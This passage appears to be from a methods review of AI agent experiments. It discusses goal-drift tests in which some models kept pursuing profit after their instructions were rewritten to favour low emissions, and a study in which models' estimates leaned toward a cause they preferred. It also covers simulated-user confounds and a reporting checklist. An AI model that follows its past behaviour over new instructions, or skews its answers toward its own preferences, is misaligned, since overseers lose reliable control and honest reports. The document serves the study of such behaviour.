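Menon and colleagues took the history from one run, which they chose because it had drifted, so the experiment can show that a bad history can spread drift but not how often weaker agents pass it on. A run in which GPT-4o mini had kept to the goal would be a useful control, since taking over from another model might itself cause drift. The new agent also inherits the portfolio. If 80 percent of it is in the wrong stocks and the agent invests correctly until the portfolio has doubled, the drift score is still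 0.4. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget.

They also tested each model on its own history. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An agent can therefore look steady over a long run while following its past behavior more than its instructions.

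Researchers can apply the same logic within a chain of thought by changing the prompt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates should favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's estimates did so about 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.6's about 58 percent.

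A model often makes several estimates before it settles on one. Betley and colleagues extracted these estimates in order and compared their paths under the two versions of the bet. This comparison cancels out any habit that affects both versions equally, such as a tendency to revise upward. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates moved up when a high answer helped the good cause and down when a low answer did, so the gap between the versions, and therefore the bias, grew during the reasoning. Qwen3.6's estimates differed between the versions from the start and then moved in much the same way under both, so its bias did not grow.

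Betley and colleagues interpret Opus 4.7's path as deliberate adjustment, but selective stopping could also produce it. Suppose each estimate has an even chance of landing on the good side, and the model stops as soon as one does, or after three tries. Half of the first estimates are on the good side, compared with 87.5 percent of the final ones, even though later estimates are no more likely to land there than the first. Runs with one or two estimates always end on the good side, while those with three do so only half the time, so longer reasoning looks less biased. Betley and colleagues found less bias in longer reasoning for most models, but they warn that this may be a selection effect, because models reasoned longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. Examining the second estimate in every run that has one would help separate the explanations. In this example, selective stopping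 alone puts half of the second estimates on the good side, and adjustment would put more there.

### When the simulated user changes too

Many of these experiments need a user, whom researchers usually simulate with another model. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this can undo the benefits of assigning conditions. Suppose a simulated user has the persona of a 30-year-old man and talks to one of two health coaches. The simulator may infer that he is a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or that he is less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The two coaches are then talking to different people despite the identical persona, so a difference in satisfaction may come from the users rather than the coaches.

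In a replay, a simulated user may act more determined when it continues an aggressive conversation than when it continues a friendly one. Any increase in harm after the aggressive history would then be partly due to the simulated user. AMEL and the giraffe experiment avoid this problem because the researchers fixed every user message in advance.

Lin and colleagues propose checking with a negative control, a question whose answer the experiment should not affect, such as one about the user's race. They measure the difference between conditions as half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. If 40 percent of simulated users say they played sports at school after talking to one coach, and 25 percent after talking to the other, the difference is 15 points, even though the choice of coach could not change whether real people had played sports at school.

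Small samples produce some difference by chance. With 50 simulated users per coach and a true share of 30 percent, the chance difference would average about 7 percentage points, so a team needs to compare its result with the difference that randomly assigned labels would give. The check also covers only the traits that the team asks about.

To reduce the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users in both conditions about further traits, draw one set of answers at random, and add it to the persona in both conditions. Adding traits closely related to the experiment, such as how much the user exercises, reduced the bias substantially. Adding less relevant traits had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the bias.

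### A reporting checklist

- Give the number of runs started and the number that each rule removed, including time-outs, minimum lengths and unreadable answers.
- Plot the average score at each turn over all runs, with the number still running. If runs stop at the event, plot the hazard.
- Next to any trend in selected runs, give the pass rate and the result of a null simulation.
- For a claim that a pattern predicts harm, fix the turn in advance and give the rate of harm with and without the pattern.
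- If only some runs were scored, give the sampling rate for each group.
- For a replay, explain how the starting point was chosen, give the number of restarts, and include a rerun with nothing changed.
- For simulated users, describe their instructions and give the result of a negative control.
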